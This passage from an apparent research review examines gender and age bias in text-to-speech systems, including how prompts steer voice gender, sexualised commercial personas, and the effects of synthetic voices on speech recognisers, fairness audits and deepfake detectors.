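BERT's scores match the voices from PromptTTS++ well, and they also rank the five groups of personality traits similarly. Flan-T5's scores do not match the voices from Parler-TTS. Flan-T5 associates the male-leaning jobs most strongly with female words, but Parler-TTS gave these jobs the fewest female voices. For VoxInstruct there is hardly any difference between the jobs to explain.

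Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the encoders and in unbalanced training data, but their evidence is only correlational because the three encoders belong to systems that also differ in training data, size and architecture. The two Parler-TTS models use the same encoder but respond differently to status, so the encoder alone cannot produce that difference. Low status lowered the female share to 25 percent in the large model and left it at 75 percent in the small one.

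The evidence on training data is more limited. In the PromptTTS++ corpus, the word "expressive" appears 15 percent more often with male speakers. Many of the descriptions that produced skewed results don't appear in the corpus's annotations. The team takes this as a sign that the encoder contributes to the skew, which is plausible, since the system's associations for those words must come from outside the annotations.

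A causal test would change one component and keep the rest the same. Researchers could remove the difference between male and female words from the encoder's output for "nurse" and generate the clips again. If the female share fell to the default, the encoder's association of "nurse" with women would be a cause. To test whether the training data is also a cause, they could train the same system twice, once on a corpus in which each description appears equally often with women and men.

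### What a two-way classifier misses

All three teams sorted the voices into male and female. The classifiers usually agree with listeners. Kuan and Lee's matched the majority judgment of three people on 391 of 400 clips, and Chen and colleagues found 95 percent agreement on 1,330 clips. Errors this rare can't produce gaps of 50 points or more. However, Kuan and Lee checked only clips made without a style prompt, so their classifier could be less accurate on styled voices, such as the gruff voice of a fisherman.

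The classifier also has to label every voice female or male, and Kuan and Lee's listeners had only the same two options. If a system responded to "nurse" with an androgynous voice, the clip would still count as one or the other, and a slight change in pitch could switch its label. A female share of 50 percent could therefore come from equal numbers of clearly male and clearly female voices, or from 500 ambiguous ones.

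Lin, Dong and colleagues note that no validated classifier or labelled speech corpus exists for non-binary or androgynous voices. Until one exists, researchers could have people rate each voice on a scale from very masculine to very feminine and publish the full distribution. This would show how often a system produces voices in the middle, but not whether non-binary listeners feel represented by them.

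### Asking the system for diversity

A simple remedy is to add a request for fairness to the prompt. Kuan and Lee separately tested three such requests on 27 of their occupations: the phrase "paying attention to diversity", a reminder that people in the occupation can be male or female, and a statement that anyone can do the job regardless of gender.

None of the three additions worked reliably. The request for diversity reduced the bias for many jobs in the two v1 models but increased or reversed it in other cases. In Large v1, the request shifted fishermen strongly towards female voices and left nurses almost unchanged. The other two additions often overcorrected, so jobs with a male bias ended up with a female one.

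Bias here is measured relative to each model's default. In Large v1, where the default is 75.7 percent, a job that exceeds the default is also further from an even split. The added words may produce more female voices whatever the job. Adding them to "Act like a person" would test this.

Chen and colleagues also state that generic requests for diversity fail, but they report no experiment that tests this. They consider adding details such as status or personality more promising. Their results show that such details can change the voice, but the effects differ between systems and are hard to predict. A developer who added "high-status" to get more male nurses would also replace one stereotype with another.

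Choosing the gender before generating the speech would be more dependable. Most systems follow a stated gender, so software could pick "male" or "female" at random and add it to any prompt that mentions neither. The developer could then set the proportions directly instead of relying on the system's associations with each job, but would still have to choose between an even split and some other benchmark. Users who want an androgynous voice would need a separate option.

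## Studies of commercial voices and their listeners

Studies of commercial voices tend to cover a few dozen voices at most and to rely on people's judgements of them, because researchers control less of a commercial service than of an open model. They can run an open model thousands of times and change one word at a time, whereas the company behind a commercial service may have picked the voices, written their descriptions and supplied the sample text.

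### Default voices in assistants

TTS products have offered both women's and men's voices for decades. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, cites DECTalk (1984) as an early example. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri nevertheless became known in the 2010s as "female by default". Critics objected that this fitted the stereotype of a secretary, as Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*.

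In April 2021 Apple began letting US users choose from four Siri voices. This removed the default, but only usage figures could show which voice most people hear. Some newer systems, such as the speech-to-speech models that Liu, Mitra and colleagues tested, have only one voice.

Székely, Gustafson and Torre (2023) responded to the criticism in *Prosody-controllable gender-ambiguous speech synthesis* by building a voice whose gender listeners cannot easily identify. They avoided the word "neutral" because people may hear such a voice as male, female, neutral or a combination of these. Many earlier attempts only shifted the pitch, which leaves the original speaker's formants unchanged.

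Székely and her team instead trained Tacotron 2 on 9.8 hours of speech from one woman and 9.8 hours from one man. The model learned an embedding of eight numbers for each speaker, and it can speak with any weighted sum of the two:

e = w_F e_F + w_M e_M

The timbre of a mixed voice could still change with its pitch, so that, for example, the voice sounded more male when the pitch fell at the end of a phrase. To prevent this, the team gave the model the average pitch of each sentence as a separate input, scaled separately for the two speakers. They then looked for mixtures to which a classifier gave neither gender a probability above 0.6. About 35 native English speakers rated three of these mixtures, along with some more clearly gendered voices, on a scale from 1 (female) through 3 ("ambiguous") to 5 (male).

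| Female weight / male weight | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1.2 |
| 70 / 30 | 1.6 |
| 30 / 32 | 2.7 |
| 50 / 46 | 2.7 |
| 65 / 57 | 2.7 |
| 30 / 70 | 3.8 |
| 0 / 100 | 4.8 |

The median ratings, like the average of 2.7, were in the ambiguous range, so the panel was probably not split evenly between "female" and "male". The voice stayed ambiguous when the team moved the pitch control up or down by 10 percent.

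However, the rating scale included "ambiguous" as an answer, an option that people don't get when they use an assistant. Székely and colleagues note a concern that most people will still sort such voices into male and female. The method may also work less well with other pairs of speakers. Its most immediate use is in research, where the same ambiguous voice could speak phrases that people associate with women or men to test whether the words alone change listeners' judgements.

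### Personality words and perceived gender

ElevenLabs, a popular commercial TTS service, lets users create a voice from a written description. Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026), in *The Sound of Silencing*, used this tool to study voice assignment with human listeners instead of a classifier. Each prompt was "a voice that sounds" followed by one of ten adjectives. Five adjectives convey status (competent, confident, educated, intelligent, professional) and five convey what linguists call solidarity, or likeability (considerate, friendly, kind, polite, warm). They ran each prompt three times and had each of the 30 resulting voices read a neutral scientific fact aloud.

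Sixty people from the US and Canada each heard ten of the voices, so about 20 people judged each voice. The clips lasted about a second so that the words wouldn't influence the answers. Listeners chose the speaker's age band, gender and race, and described the accent in their own words.

Most listeners heard 26 of the 30 voices as men's, including all 15 status voices and 11 of the 15 solidarity voices. The exceptions were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. Acoustic measurements in *Kind is the Opposite of Competent*, a poster on the same voices by Ross, Hall-Lew and colleagues, show that these four had a very high pitch, while the other 26 were close to the average for English-speaking men. Two of the "kind" voices were also among the slowest, and all three "competent" voices were low and fast. The "competent" and "confident" voices pronounced a "t" between vowels crisply,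 while the "kind" and "warm" voices used the softer American version that makes "water" sound like "wadder".

The male majority is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool produced female and male voices equally often, 26 or more of 30 voices would be male about 3 times in 100,000. The difference between status and solidarity words is less certain. Ross, Markl and colleagues report it as significant, but Fisher's exact test, counting each voice once, gives a p-value of 0.10.

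The result for "kind" is more convincing. If the four female voices had fallen at random among the 30, three of them would have shared an adjective only about 1 time in 100. But each adjective had only three voices, and three out of three is compatible with a true female share as low as about 30 percent.

The experiment also had no control prompt, such as "a voice" with no adjective, so the male majority could be the tool's default rather than a link between competence and men. All ten adjectives are compliments, so adding words such as "rude" or "lazy" would show whether the tool produces mostly male voices only for praise. The scientific sentences could also have affected the results if the service uses the text when it creates a voice. Repeating the test with sentences about cooking or the weather would check this.

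Listeners most often placed the status voices in the 35 to 44 age band and the solidarity voices in the 25 to 34 band. Because the answers were very similar for all but a few voices, the team did not analyse age further. They did not request older voices or examine how ElevenLabs describes the older voices it offers, so the study does not show what a user would get by asking for an elderly speaker. People still noticed age. In a preliminary test, 15 people described in their own words the speakers they imagined, and of their 150 descriptions, 82 mentioned age and 119 mentioned gender.

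Listeners heard four voices as women's, and they heard all four as white, with American or British accents. They disagreed about the accents of only three voices in the whole set, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Separating the voice from the script

ElevenLabs also offers ready-made personas. In 2025 its website had categories such as "seductive" and "sultry", in which nearly all the voices were female. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues found that categories such as "flirty" and "submissive" now each list two female and two male personas. They wanted to know whether listeners perceive the female and male personas similarly now that their numbers are equal.

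The team chose ten popular voices, five female and five male. Three of each gender were flirtatious personas, such as "The midnight enchantress" and "The velvet gentleman", and the other four were informative personas, such as a news anchor. The flirtatious personas read both the suggestive scripts that ElevenLabs supplies and excerpts from the Rainbow Passage, a neutral text that speech researchers often use. The informative personas read only the neutral text.

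The 120 listeners, all living in the US or Canada, belonged to four groups:

- 40 women attracted to women, exclusively or not
- 21 women attracted only to men
- 34 men attracted to men, exclusively or not
- 25 men attracted only to women

For each of 30 clips, listeners picked the three most suitable adjectives from a list of 36. Five of the 36 were sexual (exotic, flirty, intimate, seductive and sensual). The table shows how often listeners chose one of these five for the flirtatious personas.

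| Text | Female voices | Male voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive script | 57% | 46% | 11 points |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% | 18 points |
| Fall | 21 points | 28 points | |

Within each column, the voices stay the same and the text changes, so the fall measures the effect of the script. Across the neutral row, the type of text stays the same and only the voices differ. In the suggestive row, each persona had its own script, so the 11-point gap could come from either the voices or the words.

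Five of the 36 adjectives were sexual, so people choosing at random would pick a sexual one 14 percent of the time. With neutral text, people chose sexual adjectives at close to that rate for the male voices and at more than twice that rate for the female voices. For two of the three male personas, the most frequently chosen words changed from "seductive", "sensual" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense" when the script became neutral. For two of the three female personas, they remained "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate".

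Ross, Sanchez and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs make the female voices sound sexual whatever they say. The researchers did not measure breathiness, but the written descriptions of all three female personas include "breathy", while those of the male personas use terms such as "smooth". Part of the difference therefore probably comes from whoever wrote the descriptions. To test the model itself, researchers could give it two descriptions that are identical except that one says "female" and the other "male".

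Pitch does not explain the result. The flirtatious male voices averaged 70 Hz and the informative ones 111 Hz, whereas the corresponding female averages were 205 and 211 Hz. Pitch therefore differed much more between the two styles for the male voices, yet the flirtatious male voices sounded less sexual once the script was neutral. Both genders spoke more slowly in the flirtatious style, averaging 2.4 syllables per second compared with 3.8.

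In the experiment, the informative personas, such as the news anchor, did not read the suggestive scripts. If they did, and people chose sexual words for them about as often as for the flirtatious personas, the script alone would be enough to produce the effect. Also, with only three flirtatious voices per gender, one unusual persona can change an average considerably.

Across all the clips, listeners also chose dominant and positive adjectives more often for male voices and submissive adjectives more often for female voices. They chose negative adjectives about equally often for both. Because "confident" counts as both dominant and positive, a single popular word could contribute to both of those results.

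When the flirtatious personas read suggestive scripts, men attracted only to women chose more sexual words (p = 0.0088) and fewer negative ones (p = 0.0009) for the female voices than the other groups did, and more positive words for the male voices (p = 0.0017). Five types of adjective and two sets of voices make at least ten tests, and the team mentions no correction for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, would lower the limit to 0.005 for ten tests. The difference in sexual words would then no longer be significant, but the other two differences would still be.

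Of the written comments, 81 of 151 on female voices and 62 of 129 on male voices were negative. Listeners often complained that the male voices were dull or monotonous, and in seven comments called them threatening or predatory. Several people thought the female voices were trying too hard, and one described "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". Having equal numbers of female and male personas had not prevented representational harm.

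### Ratings of high- and low-pitched stock voices

Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested the quality of stock voices from two services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. They mainly studied accents, but they also sorted the voices into high and low pitch as a rough stand-in for feminine and masculine. They tested 58 voices, three for each combination of service, accent and pitch, except that Speechify had only one high-pitched Indian voice.

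The team recruited 250 people online to rate five voices each, all labelled with the listener's own accent. They answered nine questions about naturalness and intelligibility on a five-point scale, and the MOS is the average of their answers.

Michel and colleagues found that low-pitched voices scored 0.28 points lower than high-pitched ones (standard error 0.09), after adjusting for service, accent, how strict each rater was, and differences between clips. The gap was 0.31 points when they included only ratings from people who had identified the accent correctly. They also state that high- and low-pitched voices did not differ significantly across services, which conflicts with this result unless they mean only that the gap was similar in both services.

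Listeners in the BVCC dataset also rated female speakers higher. It is not clear from either result that systems synthesise women's voices better. The stock voices probably come from different people, and the women the companies recorded may have more appealing voices than the men. Ratings of those people's real recordings would help settle this, but the companies would have to supply the recordings.

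A high-pitched voice also isn't necessarily feminine. About 16 percent of answers about low-pitched ElevenLabs voices described them as high-pitched. Michel and colleagues did not ask whether the speaker sounded like a woman or a man, so some voices may have been in the wrong group for a gender comparison.

The team surveyed another 250 people about voice clones and interviewed 26 people about clones of their own voices. Each interviewee recorded themselves reading aloud for a minute, and the researchers cloned the recording with both services. The interviewees listened to their original and the two clones, rated how closely each clone matched, and described how it felt to hear them. Twelve had high-pitched voices and 14 had low-pitched ones, but the paper breaks down the ratings only by accent. Only one interviewee was 50 or older, so the interviews provide little evidence about how older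 people react to their clones.

### Listeners of different ages

People imagine a speaker behind a synthetic voice much as they do behind a human one. Ross, Markl and colleagues cite several studies of this, including *Social evaluation of text-to-speech voices by adults and children* (Lilley, Dossey and colleagues, 2025). Children are an important audience because they use talking toys, reading apps and assistants whose developers may have tested the voices only on adults.

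*Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022) compares how adolescents, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors rated four synthetic voices, one high-quality and one low-quality for each gender. Seniors found the voices significantly more attractive than any other group did, while the listeners' own gender made no difference. A product rated highly by seniors may therefore be no better than one rated lower by students.

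Overall, people preferred the high-quality voices of both genders. Young adults rated the high-quality female voice higher than both low-quality voices, and middle-aged adults preferred both high-quality voices to both low-quality ones. The study lists no significant differences between individual voices among seniors. This fits Torcoli and colleagues' finding that older people's ratings of enhanced recordings differ less between good and bad audio. The study used only one voice for each combination of gender and quality, so it can't show whether any age group prefers women's or men's voices in general.

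### From the product back to the model

A voice in a catalogue results from decisions made after training. Someone writes the description, the company decides which voices to display, and users make some of them popular. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues chose the most popular personas, which is sensible for studying what the public hears but makes their results weak evidence about what the model would do with other prompts.

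Ross, Markl and colleagues avoided this selection by generating their own voices. They suggest that the male majority arose either because the system associates men with positive qualities or because its training data contains so many men that most of its output sounds male. A prompt without an adjective would help to distinguish these explanations. But if that prompt also produced mostly male voices, the cause would still be unknown, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data or retrain the system on a more balanced set. Outsiders also cannot be sure that the service passes a prompt to the model unchanged.

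Commercial systems also change. The studies by Michel and colleagues and by Ross, Markl and colleagues used version 2 models from ElevenLabs, while the study by Ross, Sanchez and colleagues used version 3. If a later study finds fewer male voices, the company may have changed its training data, the model or only the way it handles prompts. To make comparisons between studies possible, researchers could save the audio and record the date, model version, settings and exact prompt for every voice.

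Researchers could collect larger samples even without access to the model. A team could generate 100 voices for each adjective and another 100 for "a voice", use a classifier to sort the clear cases by gender, and ask listeners to judge the rest. For a prompt that produces 87 percent male voices, 100 clips would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The team could also request voices of a 75-year-old woman and a 75-year-old man with each adjective and ask listeners to estimate their ages, which none of these studies of commercial voices has done.

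## Effects on other speech systems and on people who use synthetic voices

Developers train speech recognisers on synthetic speech and build fraud detectors to recognise it. Auditors use it to test whether other models treat speakers equally, and some people depend on it to talk. A disparity between groups of synthetic voices could carry over into each of these uses, but researchers have tested this for only some of them.

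### Recognisers trained on cloned children

A developer with too few recordings of children to train a speech recogniser might clone a few children's voices and generate the missing speech. Goodarzi and colleagues tried this with two English corpora. In ENNI, children aged 7 to 12 tell stories about pictures. In MyST, children in US grades 3 to 5 talk with a science tutor. The team took one clip of about four seconds from each of 80 children in each corpus, cloned the voices with OmniVoice and generated about 200 utterances per child. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on this speech and tested it on real recordings of other children.

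| Training data | WER, real ENNI children | WER, real MyST children |
|---|---|---|
| None (Whisper as released) | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Synthetic ENNI | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| Real ENNI | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Real and synthetic ENNI | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic MyST | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Real MyST | 17.7% | 14.6% |

For ENNI children, synthetic ENNI speech made with voice cloning lowered the word error rate by 3.4 points, and real recordings lowered it by 11. The cloned speech therefore gave about 31 percent as much improvement as the real recordings, although there was more of it (16.6 hours compared with 9.5). Adding the cloned speech to the real recordings made no significant difference.

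Synthetic MyST speech made Whisper less accurate for ENNI children. The text seems to matter more here than the voices. The word error rate for ENNI children was 17.7 percent when MyST voices read ENNI text and 24.5 percent when ENNI voices read MyST text.

Cloned speech can make a recogniser work better or worse for real children. The team gives no results by gender or age, and the ENNI test set has only 15 children, too few to compare girls with boys.

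### What happens when the pool of voices is narrow

Lin, Dong and colleagues warn about training speech recognisers on girls' voices that are nearly identical. To test this warning, researchers have to change the pool of voices while keeping the sentences and hours of speech the same.

Goodarzi and colleagues varied the number of ENNI children whose voices were cloned from 5 to 80, while keeping the total at 16,000 utterances. For other ENNI children, the word error rate (WER) stayed between 17.0 and 17.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. For MyST children, it was 22.6 percent with 5 voices, 20.8 with 40 and 21.3 with 80. Using few voices therefore raised the WER by almost two points, but only for children who differed from those in the training data.

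Other experiments gave similar but less consistent results. *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS* (2024) found that too few voices gave poor results for Min Nan, a Chinese language. In *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), a study of rural women who speak Bhojpuri, recognition generally improved as the number of cloned speakers rose from 40 to 100. In *Beyond Oversmoothing* (2024), the effect depended on the synthesiser. Going from 25 to 62 speakers lowered the WER from 78.4 to 71.3 percent with a diffusion model but raised it from 35.2 to 37.6 percent with a more deterministic one. Even with the diffusion model, the relative benefit fell from 8 percent with 100 hours of speech to 4 percent with 5,000 hours.

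None of these experiments matches the case that Lin, Dong and colleagues describe. A training set with 40 boys whose voices vary and 40 girls whose voices are nearly identical would still count as 80 speakers. Experiments that change the gender mix come closer to this case.

In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of eight older people to improve Whisper's recognition of English speakers aged 70 and over and Korean speakers aged 75 and over. Without synthetic speech, the word error rates were 4.1 percent for English and 11.6 percent for Korean.

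| Cloned speakers | English WER | Korean WER |
|---|---|---|
| 8 women | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| 6 women, 2 men | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 women, 4 men | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 women, 6 men | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| 8 men | 3.2% | 7.8% |

The mixes rank in the same order in both languages, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the English test has only 299 utterances. If they average ten words, the gap between the best and worst mix is about 20 words. Lee and colleagues don't report separate error rates for women and men, so the all-male pool may have raised error rates for women in particular or for everyone equally.

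DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, do report them. Their synthetic voices were all male because they had trained the TTS models on Bible readings by men. They feared that the resulting recognisers would do worse for women, but for Hausa the WER was on average 1.8 points higher for men on one test set and 1.3 points higher on another. (On a third set the gap was nearly 10 points, but that set had a single male sample.)

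This is reassuring, but the training data also included at least 100 hours of real Hausa speech, and the underlying model had been trained on 4.5 million hours of audio, which may have kept the male synthetic voices from worsening results for women. Also, an average over many models can't show whether women's results got worse relative to men's as the share of male synthetic speech grew.

Even when the recordings are real, the gender mix of the training data has no simple effect on the gap between women's and men's error rates in speech recognition. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) reports a gap of 0.06 points after training with no women, 1.47 with 10 percent women, 0.09 with 60 percent and 1.89 with only women.

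The harm to girls is therefore plausible but unproven. A direct test would train one recogniser on varied girls' voices and another on nearly identical ones, with the same boys' voices, sentences and hours in both, and then test both on real children:

extra harm to girls = (narrow − varied) for girls − (narrow − varied) for boys

Here "narrow" and "varied" are the word error rates (WERs) of the two recognisers. Inaccurate voices need a separate test. If a system produces middle-aged voices when asked for elderly ones, the recogniser is trained on more middle-aged speech, and the developer wrongly believes that it has improved for older people.

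Developers can also train new TTS systems on synthetic speech. *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) found that the word error rate and predicted naturalness of such a system levelled off at about 50 training speakers, while speaker similarity kept improving up to about 500. Training on a small set of girls' voices might therefore produce a system that pronounces words well in a girl's voice but copies individual girls poorly. This is only an inference, because the experiment did not vary gender or age.

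### Auditing other models with synthetic voices

In recordings of real people, the words and microphones usually differ between women and men or between young and old speakers, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups in a model's results can't be sure that the voice caused it. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, avoided this problem with TRIAD, an audit that uses only synthetic speech. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to generate 28,800 clips from 120 sentences, each spoken in 24 voice profiles and ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered. The profiles combine two genders, three age bands (young, middle-aged and older adults) and four accents. Every profile has the same sentences in the same styles, so an auditor can compare a model's results across profiles directly.

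The audit covered two commercial models that take spoken input and reply in speech, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. Each answered a comprehension question about every sentence. Accuracy differed between the best and worst age bands by 3.2 points for the OpenAI model and 2.5 for Google's. Both models recognised the speaking style more often in female voices than in male ones (71.4 against 65.2 percent for OpenAI, 73.0 against 67.9 for Google).

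These gaps are only as good as the voices. Suppose a share a of the clips in the "older adult" profiles really sound older, and artefacts in those profiles cost the model b extra points of accuracy. Then, roughly,

measured gap = a × true gap + b

A measured gap of 3.2 points could come entirely from artefacts, even if the model has no difficulty with older people (b = 3.2). It could also understate a true gap of 8 points because only 40 percent of the clips sound older (a = 0.4, b = 0). The same problem affects the gender result. If Gemini's female voices express "cheerful" and "fearful" more clearly than its male voices, any listener would recognise the style more often in the female voices.

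Shamsaie and Modarressi recognised the problem and made several checks. People who listened to 8 percent of the clips largely agreed about gender, age band and accent (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). That figure combines the three attributes, and age is usually the hardest to hear.

They also trained a simple classifier on the synthetic profiles and applied it to real conversations. It predicted people's gender correctly 96.2 percent of the time and their age "within one band" 83 percent. The age result is weak if "within one band" means at most one band off. With three bands, answering "middle-aged" every time would then score 100 percent, and random guessing would score about 78 percent if the bands were equally common.

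In a further check, the gaps for synthetic and real voices correlated strongly (0.86) across forty combinations of encoder and group. This check probably covers accents rather than gender or age, because ten encoders and four groups make forty combinations. The gaps also appeared in OpenAI's model, so they don't arise only when a Google model processes a Google voice. But both models processed the same clips, so unclear older voices would have lowered both scores.

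Synthetic speech can also be too easy for recognisers to transcribe. Before any fine-tuning, Whisper had a WER of 7.7 percent on Goodarzi and colleagues' cloned speech of ENNI children and 19.8 percent on real children's speech. Some of that difference arose because the team removed words such as "um" from the text before synthesis. An audit that compared adults with cloned children could still miss much of the difficulty that real children have with speech recognition. In the test by Considine and colleagues, by contrast, most of a large gender gap came from a few macOS voices that the recogniser could hardly transcribe.

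Bias audits need to take particular care with the pitch of their test voices. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played matched female and male voices, some real and some synthetic, to eight audio language models and asked the models to choose between words such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant" for the speaker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of a stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. Changing the pitch of the recordings changed the strength of the stereotypes, so an audit with unusually high female voices could overstate the bias that most women would meet.

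Rendering the profiles with several TTS systems would show which gaps depend on the synthesiser, and Shamsaie and Modarressi recommend this. Auditors could also include real speakers in every age band, at least as a small control group.

### Real people flagged as synthetic

A deepfake detector estimates whether a recording is human or synthetic. It can fail a person by labelling their real voice as fake or by accepting a clone of it as real.

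In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) studied the first kind of failure in six detectors. They used about 0.9 million real recordings from Common Voice and built test sets that differed in the speakers' gender, age or accent. The synthetic speech was the same in every set, so any difference between sets comes from the real speakers. The results therefore do not show whether TTS systems copy one gender less well than the other.

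The table gives the percentage of men's recordings that each detector wrongly flagged minus the percentage of women's. All the speakers had US accents.

| Detector | In their 20s | In their 30s | In their 60s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | +1.5 | +0.9 | +6.6 |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | −2.1 | −2.4 | +11.4 |
| Spec-ResNet | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| PS3DT | +22.5 | +39.9 | +11.6 |
| LFCC-GMMs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
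| MFCC-ResNet | −0.4 | +7.4 | −8.6 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most detectors flag real recordings of men as synthetic more often than those of women. That holds in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but only PS3DT has a large gap in every age group, and for two detectors the gap reverses between age groups. LFCC-GMMs has no gap because it flagged every real recording.

They also conclude that most detectors do worst with teenagers and people in their sixties, though the details again vary a lot. PS3DT flagged women in their sixties 23 points more often than women in their thirties. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged teenage girls 18 points more often than women in their sixties, whom it flagged least of all. The margins of error come from five random draws of clips. Common Voice volunteers can record many clips each, so a few prolific speakers or poor microphones may account for some of the differences.

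### Detecting clones of older people

*SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) contains real speech from 25 women and 25 men, recorded at the European Parliament in five languages, and about 236,000 synthetic imitations of those speakers, made with two TTS and two voice conversion systems. The team tested three designs of synthetic speech detector, trained on one or both of two standard datasets, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real speech it flags as fake.

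| Detector and training data | Men | Women | 20–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 7.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 15.4% | 11.7% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 12.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 15.9% | 13.7% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 11.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% | 11.3% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
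| SLS, ASVspoof 5 | 15.9% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

Four of the five detectors had their highest error rate on speakers aged 70 and over. But the study has only 50 people across five age bands, an average of ten per band, and its significance tests treat every clip as independent. Four detectors also had higher error rates for men than for women, though the team found a significant difference for only three of the five.

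If the age pattern is real, it has at least two possible causes. Clones of older people might be especially convincing, or older people's real voices might have features, such as hoarseness, that detectors mistake for artefacts. The equal error rate combines missed fakes with false alarms, so it can't distinguish between these causes. The distinction also matters because a missed fake may harm a relative who believes the call, while a false alarm harms the person whose real call gets blocked. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) adds five fairness measures because the equal error rate alone can hide uneven performance.

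Poor synthesis could make deepfakes easier to detect. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that linked better deepfake detection for female voices to high-pitched artefacts in synthetic speech. If that link holds, improving clones of women's voices would remove a clue that detectors rely on.

Training data is another possible cause. Every detector that *DeepFense* (2026) trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher error rates for women. Those trained on CodecFake, where about 81 percent of the utterances are female, had higher error rates for men. *DeepFense* names gender imbalance in the training data as the main cause. The choice of test recordings must also matter, because the ASVspoof 2019 detectors in SCDF, and most of those in FairSSD, did worse for men.

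### What phone calls do to women's voices

Phone networks and internet calls use codecs to compress speech, which loses some detail. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases*, passed recordings of 630 American speakers through six codecs at several data rates. Software called ViSQOL estimated the quality by comparing each compressed recording with its original. Men's speech scored higher with every codec.

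Cohen's d measures the gap as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d can also be converted into the chance that a random man's recording scores higher than a random woman's, which is 50 percent when there is no gap.

| Codec | Main use | Cohen's d | Chance that the man's scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
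| G.711 (μ-law) | Phone networks | 1.24 | 81% |
| G.729A | Phone networks | 1.06 | 77% |
| Opus, 8 kbps | Internet calls | 0.87 | 73% |
| Opus, 24 kbps | Internet calls | 0.23 | 56% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | Neural codec | 0.37 | 60% |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | Neural codec | 0.08 | 52% |

The two versions of G.711 have the largest gaps and are still heavily used. Infobip, the communications company where the three researchers work, handled about 4.3 billion G.711 calls in the second half of 2024.

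Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the rules built into phone codecs suit male voices better. For G.711, a simpler explanation may be the narrow frequency range. The codec takes 8,000 samples per second, so it can't carry anything above 4,000 Hz, and women's shorter vocal tracts shift more of their speech energy to higher frequencies. ViSQOL might also give different scores to male and female speech of equal quality, which a listening test could check.

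Age had no meaningful effect, but the recordings include no children, whose resonances are higher still.

All the recordings were of real people. Synthetic female voices should lose quality in the same way, since a codec processes real and synthetic speech alike, but this needs testing. If they do, the female voice of a phone agent or of a woman's communication device could sound worse on a call than it did in a studio test. The neural codecs also matter because some TTS systems generate codec tokens and turn them into audio. Any detail the codec loses from women's voices is missing from the data the TTS model learns from. The small gaps for EnCodec suggest this effect is minor.

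### People who speak through a device

For someone who can't rely on their own speech, a synthetic voice is what friends and colleagues hear every day. A voice that matches them poorly may affect whether they use a speech device at all. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the voice is a recurring barrier to adopting these devices.

Their own survey covered 53 device users in eight countries. Most found their current voice adequate for communicating, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation. Nonbinary and transgender people, and people born outside the US, rated the match between voice and identity lower than others did. The questions concerned cultural and linguistic identity, so the ratings don't isolate gender. The team also warns against generalising from so few people.

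In *Voices of 'cyborg awesomeness'*, Hope and Székely (2025) asked more directly about gender. Twelve nonbinary device users listened to synthetic voices, imagined using each one and said whether it affirmed their gender. Most of the voices came from speakers in MAGES, the corpus in which people describe their own gender. Two voices blended the same two speakers in different proportions, and one changed from one speaker to another during the sentence.

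| Voice | Average pitch | Users whose gender it affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Blend, mostly second speaker | 123 Hz | 9 of 12 |
| Tense | 127 Hz | 7 |
| Changing speaker | 169 Hz | 6 |
| Very long vocal tract | 99 Hz | 5 |
| Very short vocal tract | 193 Hz | 3 |
| Breathy | 203 Hz | 1 at most |
| Blend, mostly first speaker | 194 Hz | 0 |

In this group, the three highest voices were the least popular. All twelve people came from one mailing list, so a different group might well prefer those voices. More importantly, no voice suited everyone, so a single "nonbinary" preset would leave many users without a good match. All twelve wanted to blend speakers and change the vocal tract length themselves.

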